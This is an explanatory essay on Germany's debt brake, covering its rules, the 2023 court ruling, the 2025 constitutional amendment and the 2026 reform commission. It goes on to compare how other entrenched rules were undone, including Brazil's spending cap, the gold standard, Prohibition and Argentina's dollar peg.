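- In a natural disaster, or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously harms its finances, the Bundestag can vote to exceed the limit. It has to adopt a repayment plan at the same time.
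- The sixteen states may run no structural deficit at all.

The federal limit has applied in full since 2016, and the ban on state deficits took effect in 2020. Borrowing to buy assets the government could later sell, such as company shares, doesn't count towards the limit.

The emergency provision is an escape clause, which suspends a rule in stated circumstances. Using it takes a majority of all the Bundestag's members, which a governing coalition normally has, while amending the rule takes two thirds. In early 2025, when the Bundestag had 733 members, that meant 367 votes for an emergency and 489 for an amendment. The drafters let a coalition declare an emergency on its own, and relied on the repayment plan and the Constitutional Court to discourage it from inventing one.

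### One year's borrowing in euros

German output in 2024 was about €4,300 billion, so 0.35% of it was about €15 billion. To adjust for the business cycle, the government estimates how far output is from its normal level and multiplies the gap by a fixed factor, roughly 0.2 for the federal budget. If output is 1% below normal, the gap is €43 billion and the government may borrow an extra €8.6 billion. The table uses these figures, in billions of euros.

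| | Output 1% below normal | Normal output | Output 1% above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural limit | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Adjustment for the cycle | +8.6 | 0 | −8.6 |
| Permitted net borrowing | 23.7 | 15.1 | 6.5 |

These are small sums for a government of Germany's size. Before the pandemic, when the economy was smaller, the rule allowed a little over €10 billion in a normal year, according to *Kommission zur Schuldenbremse*, an article in the left-leaning Berlin newspaper taz.

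Repayments will use up most of this room. The government must repay nearly €11 billion a year from 2031 to 2058 on its emergency loans from the pandemic and the energy crisis, and just over €3 billion a year from 2031 on a separate fund for the armed forces. If nominal GDP grows by 2.5% a year, 0.35% of it will be about €18 billion in 2031, leaving about €4 billion after repayments.

The 0.35% figure also implies a long-run level of debt. If the government borrows a share *d* of GDP every year and GDP grows in money terms at a rate *g*, each year's debt ratio (debt as a share of GDP) is last year's ratio divided by 1 + *g*, plus *d*. The ratio eventually settles at *d* × (1 + *g*) / *g*. The Bundesbank expects real growth of only 0.4% a year in the medium term and inflation of 2%, so *g* is about 2.4%. A permanent deficit of 1.4% of GDP then leads to a debt ratio just under the EU treaties'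 reference value of 60%. A deficit of 0.35% leads to about 15%.

The drafters of 2009 therefore wrote a much stricter limit into the constitution than they needed to keep debt at 60% of GDP. The extra strictness can be defended, since the calculation leaves out emergencies and the cost of pensions and care will rise as the population ages. But a government will find it harder to justify closing a swimming pool if the goal is to bring debt down to 15% of GDP than if the goal is 60%.

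### The record on debt

Supporters of the brake can point to the fall in German government debt from around 80% of GDP in 2010 to under 60% in 2019, with budget surpluses in several of those years. The Bundesbank thinks the brake played an important part but acknowledges that economic growth and low interest rates helped. Other euro countries also had low interest rates, but their average debt ratio was about 100% in early 2025. That comparison favours the brake, though Germany differed from those countries in many other ways.

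Germany's low debt helped it in 2020. Investors lent to the government at very low interest rates by international standards, and the Bundestag used the escape clause to borrow far beyond the normal limit, as the clause's drafters had intended.

### From emergency loans to a court case

At the end of 2021 the new coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) still had permission to borrow €60 billion that had been approved for the pandemic but not needed. It moved that permission into an off-budget fund for climate and energy projects, later called the Climate and Transformation Fund, to use over the following years. In 2022 it set up a similar arrangement for relief from high energy prices, authorising the loans that year and planning to spend much of the money in later years.

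This bypassed the debt brake and helped hold the coalition together. The SPD and the Greens wanted to invest more with borrowed money, while the FDP had promised to respect the brake and not to raise taxes. The €60 billion allowed all three parties to claim they had kept their word.

Members of the Bundestag from the conservative CDU/CSU sued, and on 15 November 2023 the Constitutional Court declared the transfer void. It held that emergency loans must serve the emergency that justified them, and that the government had not explained well enough how climate projects would help the country recover from the pandemic. An emergency declaration for one year also covers only that year's borrowing, so the government could not save unused borrowing authority for later years. The Bundestag had also passed the 2021 supplementary budget after the year had ended.

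The ruling affected much more than €60 billion, because the government had built other reserves in the same way. The Bundesbank reports that legislators withdrew about €250 billion of reserves built from emergency borrowing and declared another emergency for 2023 to cover money already spent. Wortmann and Petersen (2024) wrote in *Mehr Spielraum für investive Staatsausgaben schaffen*, a policy brief for the private foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, that the ruling had put the debt brake back at the top of the political agenda.

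The government then looked for other gaps in the rule. Its draft budget for 2025 replaced some investment grants to Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, with purchases of the company's shares, which didn't count as borrowing under the brake. The Bundesbank questioned whether this made economic sense. The railway would get the same money for the same tracks either way.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the coalition had taken the more difficult route of amending the Basic Law, together with the CDU/CSU, to create a €100 billion fund for the armed forces outside the debt brake. The fund was legally sound, but it provided a fixed sum for a permanent need. By early 2025 the government expected the money to run out by the end of 2027, after which defence would need about €30 billion more a year from the regular budget.

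The coalition fell almost exactly a year after the judgment. Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD wanted to declare another emergency because of the war in Ukraine. His finance minister, Christian Lindner of the FDP, refused, and Scholz dismissed him. *Agency on credit*, a commentary by the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes the collapse to the parties' disagreement over borrowing limits. A weak economy and other quarrels contributed, but the three parties had also lost the money that let them avoid choosing between their incompatible fiscal promises.

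### Did the rule hold investment down?

Nobody seriously disputes that Germany needs to repair and build a great deal of infrastructure, but people disagree about why the work hasn't happened. OSW collects estimates of €180 billion for federal roads, €250 billion for railways, €67 billion for schools and kindergartens and €50 billion for hospitals, a total of €547 billion.

Cuny (2025), in *Vorschlag zur Ergänzung der Schuldenbremse um eine kaufmännische Sichtweise*, says that the brake prevents necessary investment and proposes that the state keep its accounts more as a business does. Wortmann and Petersen argue that the need for investment would overwhelm regular budgets under the existing rule. iwd's *Schuldenbremse* (2024), an article from an employer-funded economic institute, calculates that if the federal government had been free since 2007 to make net investments of up to 1% of GDP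 a year, it could have invested about ten times as much as it did. If it had used that freedom only from 2019, federal debt would have been nearly 49% of GDP in 2024, about five percentage points higher than it was. The calculation assumes that the government would have found projects for all the money.

Defenders of the brake deny that a lack of money held back investment. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025), a pro-market think tank, says that governments lacked the will to put investment first. Feld (2026), in *Für eine Schuldenbremse mit Biss*, written for a business association close to the CDU, argues that a strict brake protects future generations and the stability of Europe. The best evidence on this side comes from the Bundesbank, which found that in normal years the federal government never used up the borrowing the brake allowed. The bank attributes the shortfall in investment to slow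 planning and approval and long court cases rather than to the ceiling. OSW adds that much of the money in the climate fund and the federal budget went unspent, and that Germany had 1.5 million unfilled jobs.

Unused room is strong evidence, since a ceiling the government never reaches can't directly stop it from spending. But the Bundesbank says part of the gap came from cautious budgeting, because finance ministers wanted a margin in case of bad news and would have needed a smaller one without a ceiling. Unused federal room also didn't help the states, which could run no structural deficit after 2020 and which, together with local governments, carry out a large share of public building. The Bundesbank observes that governments short of money tend to postpone investment before they cut day-to-day spending, and a strict limit makes that habit more damaging.

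However, much of the investment backlog built up over decades, partly before the debt brake existed. The limit probably made the problem somewhat worse, but planning rules and staff shortages would probably have kept investment low under a looser limit too. Whether the brake was a mistake remains disputed. It had the intended effect on debt, but neither side has conclusive evidence about its effect on investment.

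### The amendment of March 2025

The CDU/CSU promised in its election programme to keep the debt brake. On 25 February 2025, two days after winning the election, its leader Friedrich Merz ruled out a reform in the near future, according to *Merz und die Schuldenbremse*, a commentary critical of him. Three days later, President Trump and President Zelensky of Ukraine quarrelled in public at the White House. Merz has said this convinced him that Europe had to do far more for its own defence. OSW doubts this and thinks he had known for a long time that the regular budget could not pay for his plans.

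Merz had little time, because the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens had won 413 of the 630 seats in the new parliament, seven short of two thirds. They would have needed votes from The Left, which opposes borrowing for defence, or from the far-right AfD, which opposes borrowing for investment. The CDU's statutes forbid cooperation with either. The three parties had enough votes in the outgoing Bundestag, which kept its full powers until the new one met, so they recalled it.

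The Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March 2025. OSW gives the vote as 512 to 206, while other published accounts give 513 to 207. The difference looks like a correction to the result the chair announced, though none of these accounts explains it. Both counts exceeded the required two-thirds majority, which was 489 of the 733 members. The Bundesrat approved the amendment three days later with 53 of its 69 votes.

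The amendment made three changes:

- **Defence.** Spending on defence and security above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the limit. This covers the armed forces, civil defence, the intelligence services and aid to countries under illegal attack, such as Ukraine, and there is no upper limit.
- **The states.** Together they may now run a structural deficit of up to 0.35% of GDP.
- **Infrastructure.** The federal government may borrow €500 billion over twelve years for a fund outside the brake. Of this, €100 billion goes to the states and €100 billion to the climate fund. The government has to spend at least 10% of its core budget on investment, so that the fund adds to normal investment and doesn't replace it.

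The adjustment for the business cycle and the escape clause stayed as they were, as Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, points out.

The defence exemption is by far the larger change in any one year. If Germany spends 3.5% of GDP on defence, as it has promised its NATO allies, it can borrow 2.5% of GDP for it. At 2024 GDP, that is about €108 billion a year, or about seven times the total borrowing the 0.35% limit allowed.

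Merz needed the votes of the SPD and the Greens, who, according to OSW, would not have supported more defence borrowing without the infrastructure fund. The Greens also obtained the climate money and a reference in the constitution to climate neutrality by 2045. Commentators have asked why money for bridges had to be approved in such a hurry, when the bridges had been in poor condition long before the quarrel in Washington. The main reason is that the package as a whole had a two-thirds majority, while perhaps none of its parts would have had one separately.

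In a poll two days after the vote, 64% of Germans thought the amendment was right, although 44% of CDU/CSU supporters said they felt betrayed by their own leader.

### What the new borrowing has paid for

The debt ratio is rising again. The Bundesbank's *Public finances* (August 2026) puts it at 63.5% in 2025 and projects roughly 70% by 2028. The bank's reform paper, *Wie die Schuldenbremse weiterentwickelt werden könnte* (November 2025), projects about 90% in 2040 and more than 100% later if the rules stay as they are. According to the commentary on Merz, the Bundestag has approved about €210 billion of new debt for 2027, counting the core budget and the two special funds, and federal interest payments could rise from about €30 billion in 2026 to about €81 billion in 2030.

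The article also cites a study by the ifo Institute in Munich of federal investment in the first half of 2026. It found that more than half of the infrastructure fund's borrowing had produced no matching increase in investment over the level before the fund existed. This was mainly because the government was investing less from its regular budget. If a ministry moves a planned bridge repair from the budget to the fund, it frees money for something else, but no additional bridge is repaired. The Bundesbank likewise said in its August report that the special loans are closing budget gaps.

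This supports the defenders' view that priorities mattered more than the limit. It also suggests that the requirement to spend 10% of the core budget on investment was too weak to protect the extra money. But six months is a short time, and OSW had expected the full effect only in 2028 or 2029 because projects take so long to prepare.

### A commission with three answers

The coalition agreement between the CDU/CSU and SPD promised a permanent reform. Its plan, quoted in *Eine Agenda für die Expertenkommission zur Schuldenbremse* (Schuster-Johnson and Sigl-Glöckner 2025), was to appoint experts and finish the legislation by the end of 2025. The government set up the commission in July 2025, and its fifteen members, politicians and academics, began meeting in September. They ended their work in July 2026 without a common proposal.

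The Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, reported the result just before the members handed it over. A large majority agreed that limiting the structural deficit is a sensible way to control debt, and that defence spending should return to the regular budget and the normal limit in the medium term. On everything else, the members fell far short of the two-thirds majority they needed among themselves.

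The CDU/CSU's members proposed a "breathing debt brake". The federal government and the states would each keep the limit of 0.35% as long as total debt exceeds 60% of GDP, and defence would move back into the regular budget in steps between 2029 and 2035. Debt would fall quickly, but the newspaper notes that the plan would cut federal borrowing by more than €100 billion a year, when federal tax revenue is a little over €400 billion. It doubts that any government could manage this without severe disruption.

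The SPD's side proposed an "investment-oriented debt brake". It would keep the two 0.35% limits and let the federal government and the states borrow another 0.8% of GDP for railways, bridges, digital networks and education, for a total of 1.5%. Defence spending would have until 2040 to return to the limits. The extra 0.8% is roughly what the infrastructure fund spends each year, and is meant to keep investment from dropping abruptly when the fund runs out. By the formula above, a steady deficit of 1.5% leads to a debt ratio slightly over 60%, consistent with the newspaper's report that debt would drift back towards 60% over several decades.

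The third proposal, by the economists Philippa Sigl-Glöckner and Isabella Weber, would limit the growth of government spending over several years, in line with the EU's fiscal rules, and make full employment a constitutional goal equal to limiting debt. They would not favour investment over other spending, because they don't want the constitution to restrict elected politicians. Press accounts give no borrowing figure for their plan.

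The reasoning behind it appears in earlier work. Krahé, Sigl-Glöckner and Steitz argue that the debt brake ignores interest rates and growth, which determine whether a debt is affordable. Schuster-Johnson (2025), in *Eine ökonomisch sinnvolle Schuldenregel*, estimated that a similar rule based on the EU's would let all levels of government together borrow up to €30 billion more a year than under the original brake.

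The table compares the proposals with two from outside the commission, one from the Bundesbank and one from four Green state finance ministers, who published theirs after the commission had failed (*Grüne Finanzminister legen Vorschlag zur Schuldenbremse vor*). The limits cover the federal government and the states together, and the euro amounts are based on 2024 output.

| Proposal | Yearly structural limit | In euros | Defence exemption |
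|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU members | 0.7% of GDP while debt is above 60% | €30 billion | Ends in steps, 2029–2035 |
| SPD members | 1.5%, of which 0.8% for investment | €65 billion | Ends by 2040 |
| Sigl-Glöckner and Weber | A path for spending under EU rules | No figure | Returns in the medium term, by the commission's majority view |
| Bundesbank | 1.0% while debt is above 60%, otherwise 1.5%; 0.8% of it for investment | €43 billion or €65 billion | Ends in steps, 2030–2035 |
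| Green finance ministers | 1.0% from 2036 | €43 billion | Shrinks from the 2030s and ends as early as possible |

The Bundesbank's plan gives the most detail on how to withdraw an exception. The government can now borrow for defence spending above 1% of GDP. The bank would raise that threshold by half a percentage point a year, to 1.5% in 2030 and 4% in 2035, and abolish the exemption in 2036. If defence costs 3.5% of GDP, the government could borrow 2% of GDP for it in 2030 and nothing by 2034, so each year's budget would have to absorb only an extra 0.5% of GDP.

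The bank also wants to let the government borrow for investment only if it can show that the investment is additional. The government would compare investment as a share of GDP with the share in a base year. If the share rose from 1.5% to 2%, the government could borrow the extra 0.5% of GDP. If it only moved old projects into a new account, the share would stay at 1.5% and it could not borrow for investment. Even under this plan, the debt ratio would not fall below 60% until the mid-2050s.

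No version has come close to a vote in the months covered by reports. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil of the SPD, said in July that he still wanted a reform and would take it to the leaders of the coalition parties (dpa-AFX's *Klingbeil hält an Schuldenbremsen-Reform fest* (2026)). In August, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) described the CDU/CSU and SPD as just as divided as their experts, and the Bundesbank noted that the commission's report was not yet available. Even if the coalition agrees, it will face the problem that Merz avoided in March 2025, because the parties that created the defence exemption no longer have the two-thirds majority they would need to remove it.

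### Why the exceptions grew

The escape clause suited a pandemic. It let the Bundestag borrow quickly and without a limit on the amount, and required repayment. Rearmament and repairs to worn-out railways, by contrast, are predictable and cost a great deal every year for a decade or more. For these the drafters had provided only the basic €15 billion a year. The coalition of 2021 therefore stretched the escape clause to cover them. When the Court stopped that, the next majority created exceptions large enough to make the old limit almost irrelevant.

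| Exception | What activates it | Limit on the amount | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for the cycle (2009) | A weak economy | A fixed share of the shortfall in output | When the economy recovers |
| Escape clause (2009) | A vote by a majority of the Bundestag's members | None, but a repayment plan | After the budget year |
| Armed forces fund (2022) | A constitutional amendment | €100 billion | When the money runs out |
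| Defence exemption (2025) | Defence spending above 1% of GDP | None | No end date |
| Infrastructure fund (2025) | A constitutional amendment | €500 billion | After twelve years |

The war in Ukraine and Trump's policy explain why defence became urgent, but they don't explain the infrastructure fund or the lack of any cap on defence borrowing. This weakens the strongest objection to this account, which is that these events caused the amendment and that no drafter in 2009 could have foreseen them. A moderate reform had been available since 2022, when the Bundesbank proposed higher borrowing limits that kept the aim of sound public finances. Its updated version, published in the same month as the amendment, would have let the federal government borrow 1.4% of GDP a year, or 0.9% with debt above 60%, mostly for additional investment. In 2022 few politicians wanted to risk losing votes by slightly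 loosening a popular rule. By March 2025 the parties had about three weeks to act, and an unlimited exemption was quicker to agree on than a carefully calculated one.

Defenders of the brake could say instead that governments are at fault for refusing to set priorities, and that wider exceptions in 2009 would only have let them borrow more and sooner. The pre-2009 rule supports this, since its broad exception for investment meant that it hardly restrained anyone. A drafter has to avoid making a rule either too strict or too loose, and this depends largely on giving each exception a cap and a definition that somebody checks. An allowance of perhaps 1% of GDP for additional investment, with a check at the end of the year, would have been much looser than the 2009 rule and still much tighter than what replaced it.

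The four Green finance ministers have suggested changing the escape clause to let the Bundestag declare an emergency for several years at once, so that a government could spend crisis loans as projects become ready. This would legalise some of what the Court struck down in 2023. It would also make the clause more tempting to use, which is a good reason to limit the amount borrowed under it.

The EU has also tried an exception for defence spending but, unlike Germany's, it is capped. From 2025 to 2028, a member state that spends more on defence may run a deficit up to 1.5% of GDP higher than its agreed plan allows. The Bundesbank, which is critical of most exceptions, calls this one suitably defined and limited in size and duration. Even so, in the spring of 2026 the European Commission proposed letting states use it for energy projects as well, and the Bundesbank objected that almost any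 spending might qualify. But the Commission asked for at most 0.3% of GDP a year, because it had to argue from the existing cap.

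## Undoing an entrenched rule: the ways out and what each costs

Germany's parties loosened the debt brake by adding exemptions while leaving its core in place. The other six ways out of a bad entrenched rule are to repeal it, suspend it for a time, find a way around it, persuade a court to read it differently, stop enforcing it, or openly abandon it.

Before choosing a way out, reformers should find out which part of the rule causes the harm and where that part is written. Americans got beer back within weeks in 1933 because the alcohol limit was in an ordinary statute, which Congress could change without amending the Constitution. Reformers should also check whether the rule contains its own procedure for exceptions. If neither check helps, they have to work out whether they have enough votes to change the rule itself.

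### Full repeal

Repeal needs at least the majority that the rule demands, and it does the least damage to trust in other rules because it follows the agreed procedure. Reformers may wait decades for the votes, but once they have them repeal can be quick, as with the ten months it took to end Prohibition.

In the United States, the wait for a constitutional amendment has probably grown longer. Kay notes in *Updating the Constitution* that approving a proposed amendment took 44 House members in 1789 and takes 290 now, and that the number of states needed to ratify has risen from ten to 38. But the states have failed to ratify only six of the 33 amendments Congress has sent them, which suggests that Congress is the harder step.

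Reformers also have to persuade people who agree with them but don't want the constitution changed. Between 1995 and 2006, the House voted six times by two thirds for an amendment allowing Congress to punish desecration of the flag. The Senate fell short each time, in 2006 by a single vote. Kay points out that opponents mostly avoided defending flag burners and warned against tampering with the First Amendment. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* cites research finding that Americans who revere the Constitution are less likely to support any change to it.

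### Why people who would gain may still vote no

The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) that a majority can vote against a reform that would benefit most voters, even if every voter is rational and well informed about its overall effects. Rodrik later illustrated this with 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them $5 each and take $1 from each of the others, for a net gain of $206. If everyone knew which group they were in, it would pass by 51 to 49.

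Suppose instead that 49 voters know they will gain, and the other 51 know only that two of them will gain $5 each and 49 will lose $1 each. Each of the 51 therefore has an expected loss of (49 × $1 − 2 × $5) / 51, or about 76 cents. They all vote no, and the reform fails. If somebody imposed it anyway, the two who gained would find out who they were, and a vote to keep it would pass by 51 to 49.

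The result depends on the potential losers being concentrated among the uncertain voters. If nine of the 51 stood to gain instead of two, each of the 51 would expect to gain about 6 cents and would vote yes. But the example resembles the choice facing a Californian renter who doesn't know whether she will ever buy a house and benefit from changing Proposition 13.

In theory, the winners could solve the problem by promising compensation. If they each paid 96 cents to cover the $49 of losses, nobody would have a reason to vote no. But once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and can cancel the payments. The uncertain voters can foresee this, so the compensation has to be hard to cancel, such as a payment made in advance.

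### Carve-outs: Brazil's spending cap

Carve-outs largely avoid this uncertainty because the people who gain usually know who they are. Carve-outs can also pass quickly, but they usually give every group left out a precedent to cite.

In December 2016 Brazil amended its constitution to freeze federal spending, apart from debt interest, for 20 years. The total could rise only with inflation, and the president could propose a new adjustment formula only from the tenth year. Pensions kept growing under other laws, so everything else had to shrink to make room. An amendment in Brazil needs three fifths of both houses, in two rounds of voting, which means 308 of the 513 deputies and 49 of the 81 senators. Congress found those majorities for exceptions again and again:

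- In September 2019 it exempted money from oil auctions that the federal government shared with states and municipalities.
- In March 2021 it allowed 44 billion reais of emergency payments to households outside the cap.
- In December 2021 it passed two amendments, which changed the period used to measure inflation and postponed some debts that courts had ordered the government to pay. Together they made room for roughly 100 billion reais in 2022.
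- In July 2022, three months before a general election, it allowed about 41 billion reais of extra benefits and subsidies.
- In December 2022 it raised the next year's cap by 145 billion reais and, in a separate amendment, exempted money for nurses' minimum pay.

That makes seven amendments in a little over three years. Other counts differ, partly because the government paid for most of its pandemic relief in 2020 under the original text's exception for unforeseen emergencies.

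One of the December 2022 amendments also required the president to propose a replacement by the end of August 2023. The new law lets spending grow by 70% of the real growth in revenue, with a minimum of 0.6% and a maximum of 2.5% a year. Changing it takes a majority of all members of each house rather than three fifths.

People disagree about whether the cap was a mistake. Its defenders credit it with helping to bring down interest rates after 2016, although a deep recession was also pushing them down. Critics blame it for holding down public investment. Either way, the three-fifths requirement did little to protect the cap, because the majority that could have repealed it in 2019 chose to vote for one exception at a time.

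### Temporary suspension

Suspending a rule is politically easier than repealing it because the rule's supporters can expect it to return. A suspension needs either an escape clause or a vote, and can take effect within days. Colorado's voters agreed in 2005 to suspend their state's revenue limit for five years, though the same measure permanently changed the limit's formula.

How much a suspension damages trust depends on whether the rule returns. In September 1931 the British Parliament took one day to suspend the law that let people exchange pounds for gold at a fixed price. Britain never restored it, and Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, found that hardly anyone there proposed doing so. People who have seen a suspension become permanent may be less willing to agree to the next one.

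### Working around the text: bypass, reinterpretation and non-enforcement

A government can bypass a rule by simple majority, often within one budget year, and at first it doesn't have to buy anyone's support. The cost comes later if a court blocks the bypass, as happened to Germany's coalition in 2023. Even a successful bypass makes other rules less credible, because voters see that governments can comply on paper without complying in practice.

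A court can reinterpret a rule only if someone brings a suitable case and a majority of the judges agree, and nobody controls the timing. Kay credits American judges with adapting an outdated constitution to modern government, including by expanding federal power and forbidding kinds of discrimination that its framers accepted. But he sees serious drawbacks. The judges are appointed for life, so their changes lack the popular consent that an amendment requires. Unlike amendments, their rulings can also apply to things people have already done.

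Success in court can weaken the formal procedure too. In 1972 Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned discrimination by sex, and ten years later it was still three states short of ratification. During that decade the Supreme Court found much of the same protection in the Fourteenth Amendment. Kay suggests that the campaign may have reached its goal by another route, or that the court victories may have removed the urgency it needed to win the last three states. A later court can also withdraw what an earlier one granted, which is harder to do with an amendment.

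Officials can also stop enforcing a rule, as New York did with Prohibition in 1923. This takes an ordinary vote, or no vote if officials ignore violations. But the rule remains law, so a later government can enforce it against people who had stopped worrying about it.

Ignoring a rule works equally well against good rules, which is a risk of recommending it. The Fifteenth Amendment promised Black men the vote in 1870, but Southern states evaded it for decades, and Congress passed effective enforcement only in 1965. Kay quotes a law professor, Joseph Long, who wrote in 1915 that the "practical nullification" of these protections met with "general satisfaction". Long used this as an argument against an amendment for women's suffrage.

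### Open abandonment: the gold standard

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price and let gold move freely across its borders. Parliaments could usually change that price by ordinary law, so the barriers were mainly practical. Bankers and politicians believed that breaking the promise would bring back inflation and ruin the country's credit. When the Great Depression began in 1929, the promise stopped central banks from cutting interest rates and expanding the money supply, because doing so would have drained their gold.

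Eichengreen and Sachs compared ten Western European countries in 1935. Britain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland had left gold in the autumn of 1931, while France and the Netherlands were still on it and Belgium had only just left. Industrial production in France, the Netherlands and Belgium was still below its 1929 level. The early leavers had grown much faster. Across the ten countries, the relationship was roughly:

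Industrial production in 1935 = 153.9 − 0.69 × the currency's gold value in 1935

Currency values and output are both percentages of their 1929 levels. The pound had fallen to 59% of its old gold value, which gives a predicted output of about 113, or 13% above 1929. A country whose currency kept its full value, like France, has a predicted output of about 85. These predictions come from a fitted line that accounts for a little over half of the variation between countries.

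Eichengreen and Sachs argue that devaluation caused recovery and not the reverse. They point out that devaluation came first in every case, and that fast-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth can't have forced them off the gold standard. They also argue that whether a country devalued depended heavily on its experience in the 1920s. The French had been through repeated currency crises between 1922 and 1926 and wouldn't consider devaluation until 1936, whereas Britain, which had worked hard to restore its pre-war gold price, gave it up with little regret. So reformers most need to persuade the people who remember the problem the rule was meant to solve.

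Countries that left gold early gained partly at other countries' expense. By the same method, a country whose currency fell as far as the pound would have increased its gold reserves by about a third, and one that stayed on gold would have lost 40%. The corresponding figures for export volume are about 95% and 64% of the 1929 level. Eichengreen and Sachs conclude that devaluation hurt neighbouring countries, but that all would have benefited if they had devalued together and put more money into circulation.

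*The Ends of 30 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2020) later tested the idea on more countries. It used a modern forecasting model and economic data from the time to estimate, month by month, what inflation people could have expected. In nearly all the countries that left gold on a clear date, expected inflation then rose, so the real cost of borrowing fell. The pattern is less clear in Japan, Sweden and British India, where expected inflation was already rising.

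How countries left the gold standard also seems to have mattered. Germany and Hungary restricted foreign exchange in 1931 but kept the official gold price, and the German government went on cutting wages and prices. Ellison and colleagues suggest that such controls may not have been enough to convince people that deflation had ended. Openly abandoning a rule avoids this disadvantage of bypassing it.

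The published version, *The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2024), reaches the same conclusion with several statistical methods. The American Economic Association's *Recovering from economic depressions* (2024) reports that output rebounded strongly in many countries after they left gold, especially in the United States, but kept falling in several others. The evidence that leaving gold ended deflation is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to a quick recovery everywhere.

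### When contracts depend on the rule: Argentina

Argentina's convertibility law of April 1991 fixed the peso at one dollar and, with limited exceptions, barred the central bank from issuing pesos that it couldn't back with dollars. The law ended years of extreme inflation. Congress could have repealed it like any other law, but by the late 1990s so many contracts depended on it that repeal would have bankrupted much of the country.

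*Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003) explains how this happened. Banks lent heavily in dollars, even to households and firms that earned only pesos. Regulators could have made such loans more expensive, but that would have suggested that the government expected the peso to fall. For the same reason, the government borrowed in dollars at home. It also let privatised utilities set their charges in dollars, because the companies didn't fully trust the one-to-one rate. Each of these decisions made the promise to keep that rate more believable and raised the cost of breaking it.

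After Brazil devalued its currency in January 1999, the peso was badly overvalued and Argentina was in recession. The provinces and the federal government got around the ban on printing money by paying some of their bills with small-denomination bonds that circulated like cash. By the end of 2001 these bonds came to about 26% of the pesos in circulation. Depositors were withdrawing their money, and 47 of the 50 largest banks had lost deposits over the previous year. In December the government limited withdrawals, riots followed, and in January 2002 Congress ended the one-to-one rate with the dollar.

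The government then had to decide who would bear the losses. Suppose a bank held $100 million in deposits and had lent it all out as mortgages. If the contracts had stayed in dollars, households paid in pesos would have owed three times as many pesos once the dollar rose to three pesos later in 2002. Instead, the government converted loans at one peso per dollar and deposits at 1.4, so the bank would have had 100 million pesos in loans and 140 million in deposits to repay. Its depositors would have lost as well, since a $100 deposit became 140 pesos, worth only about $47 at three pesos to the dollar. To cover the banks' losses, the state promised them bonds that de la Torre and colleagues put at 14.6 billion pesos.

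They compare this with three other exits:

- Letting the peso float and leaving all contracts in dollars would have corrected the exchange rate, but it would have bankrupted many borrowers and then their banks.
- Adopting the dollar outright might have stopped the run on the banks if the government had done it before 2001. It would have left wages and prices to fall slowly through a long recession.
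- Keeping existing contracts in dollars while introducing a new, floating currency for wages, prices and new contracts would have respected savers' rights and allowed some adjustment. This is the exit they prefer.

They judge the forced conversion the worst of the four, because it destroyed property rights and gave savers a strong reason to get out of pesos. Their ranking benefits from hindsight, and their preferred exit would still have left many households with dollar debts they couldn't pay. But their argument about timing is persuasive. The IMF had lent Argentina large sums to defend the peg, and its evaluators later concluded, similarly, that the money spent in 2001 could have been better used to soften the exit.

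A government is unlikely to abandon such a rule while doing so would do little damage, because the rule still appears to be working. A drafter can reduce the problem at the start by requiring long contracts to state what happens if the rule ends. This makes the rule slightly less credible, and Argentina's government refused to accept that loss of credibility.

### The cases compared

The dates when good evidence of harm appeared are judgements. An entry is marked as disputed where people disagree about the date or about whether the rule was a mistake.

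| Rule | Years in force | From evidence of harm to correction | Route | Share undone | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Prohibition | 14 (1920–1933) | About 7, counting from the poisonings of the mid-1920s (disputed) | Non-enforcement, then repeal | All of the national ban | State and local bans |
| Britain's gold standard | 6 (1925–1931) | About 2 (disputed) | Suspension that became abandonment | All | Nothing of the rule |
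| France's gold standard | 8 (1928–1936) | About 4, counting from the recovery of countries that had left | Abandonment | All | Five more years of lost output than Britain (disputed) |
| Argentina's convertibility law | 11 (1991–2002) | About 3 (disputed) | Bypass, then abandonment | All | Default, converted contracts, bonds for the banks |
| Brazil's spending cap | 7 of a planned 20 (2016–2023) | About 4, counting from the first exception (disputed) | Seven loosening amendments, then replacement | All | A looser limit in an easier law |
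| California's two-thirds vote on budgets | 77 (1933–2010) | About 1, counting from the IOUs of 2009 (disputed) | Partial repeal by initiative | The budget vote | Two thirds for taxes |
| Colorado's ratchet | 13 (1992–2005) | About 2 | Suspension and a new formula | Its effect on the state budget | The text, and its effect on some local governments |
| Germany's debt brake | 16 so far when amended (2009–2025) | About 3, counting from the Bundesbank's 2022 proposal (disputed) | Bypass, then carve-outs | Most of the limit on defence, part of the rest | The 0.35% limit and the escape clause |
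| Proposition 13 | 48 and continuing (since 1978) | Not corrected (disputed) | Carve-outs and a court ruling | A small part | The 1% rate and the 2% limit |

A recession or financial crisis preceded most of the large changes in the table. The clearest exception is Brazil's replacement, which followed a change of president. The crises made reform possible, but they left reformers with little time or money to compensate anyone.

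### Cases chosen because they failed

These cases are in the table because something went wrong, so they can't show how often entrenched rules fail. Most entrenched rules attract no attention. The United States has repealed one of its 27 constitutional amendments, or one of 17 excluding the Bill of Rights. That is a very rough lower bound on the failure rate, since it counts bad amendments that were never repealed as successes.

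The verdict on a rule can also depend on when it is judged. A study of Argentina in 1998 would have found that its rule had ended hyperinflation, survived a run in 1995 that took almost a fifth of bank deposits, and brought average growth of 6.4% a year since 1991. The World Bank ranked the country's bank regulation second among the emerging economies it compared. By 2001, the same law had clearly failed.

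The comparison of countries on and off gold is less exposed to this problem. Eichengreen and Sachs included every Western European economy with comparable data, whether or not it had left gold, so they could compare similar countries under both policies. They excluded the United States because they thought the Depression had largely started there. None of the other cases has such a control group, though the studies of alcohol laws come close for particular effects.

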